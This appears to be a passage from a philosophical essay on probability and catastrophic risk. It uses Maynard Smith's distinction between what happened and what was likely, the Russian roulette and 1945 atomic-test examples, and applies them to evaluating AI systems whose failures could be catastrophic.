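On one of two readings, Maynard Smith's argument does not apply when a single failure could be catastrophic. He could call the levitating infant unlucky because other carriers of the gene might be born, and their lives would show whether it was useful. If the infant's death had ended the human species, a high expected number of offspring would not have made up for the loss, and there would have been no later carriers to reveal a mistaken judgement about the gene.

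On the second reading, only two parts of the method fail. The first is summarising a type's prospects with an average, since a high average can hide near-certain extinction. The second is estimating the underlying probability from observed frequencies. Maynard Smith's distinction between what happened and what was likely to happen still holds, and it guards against complacency as well as alarm. Taleb and colleagues point out that nobody would call Russian roulette safe because the last player lived. The player was lucky, just as the infant was unlucky, and surviving did not make the game any safer.

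The second reading is better. The lack of past catastrophes, possible survivorship bias and errors in a calculation make it harder to find out how likely a catastrophe is, but that is still the question. Evaluators can also study a system's propensity before any catastrophe has happened. Jones and colleagues proposed their forecasts partly for risks where even one failure could be catastrophic. However, realistic test queries are hardest to find for a kind of disaster nobody has seen.

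But uncertainty about a system's propensity also matters, because people have to act before they know what it is. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, so the bomb's propensity to do it was zero. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because nobody could be sure of that at the time and people can only act on their best current estimate. Similarly, an evaluator may be right to restrict an AI system even if years of study later show that it could never have caused a catastrophe.
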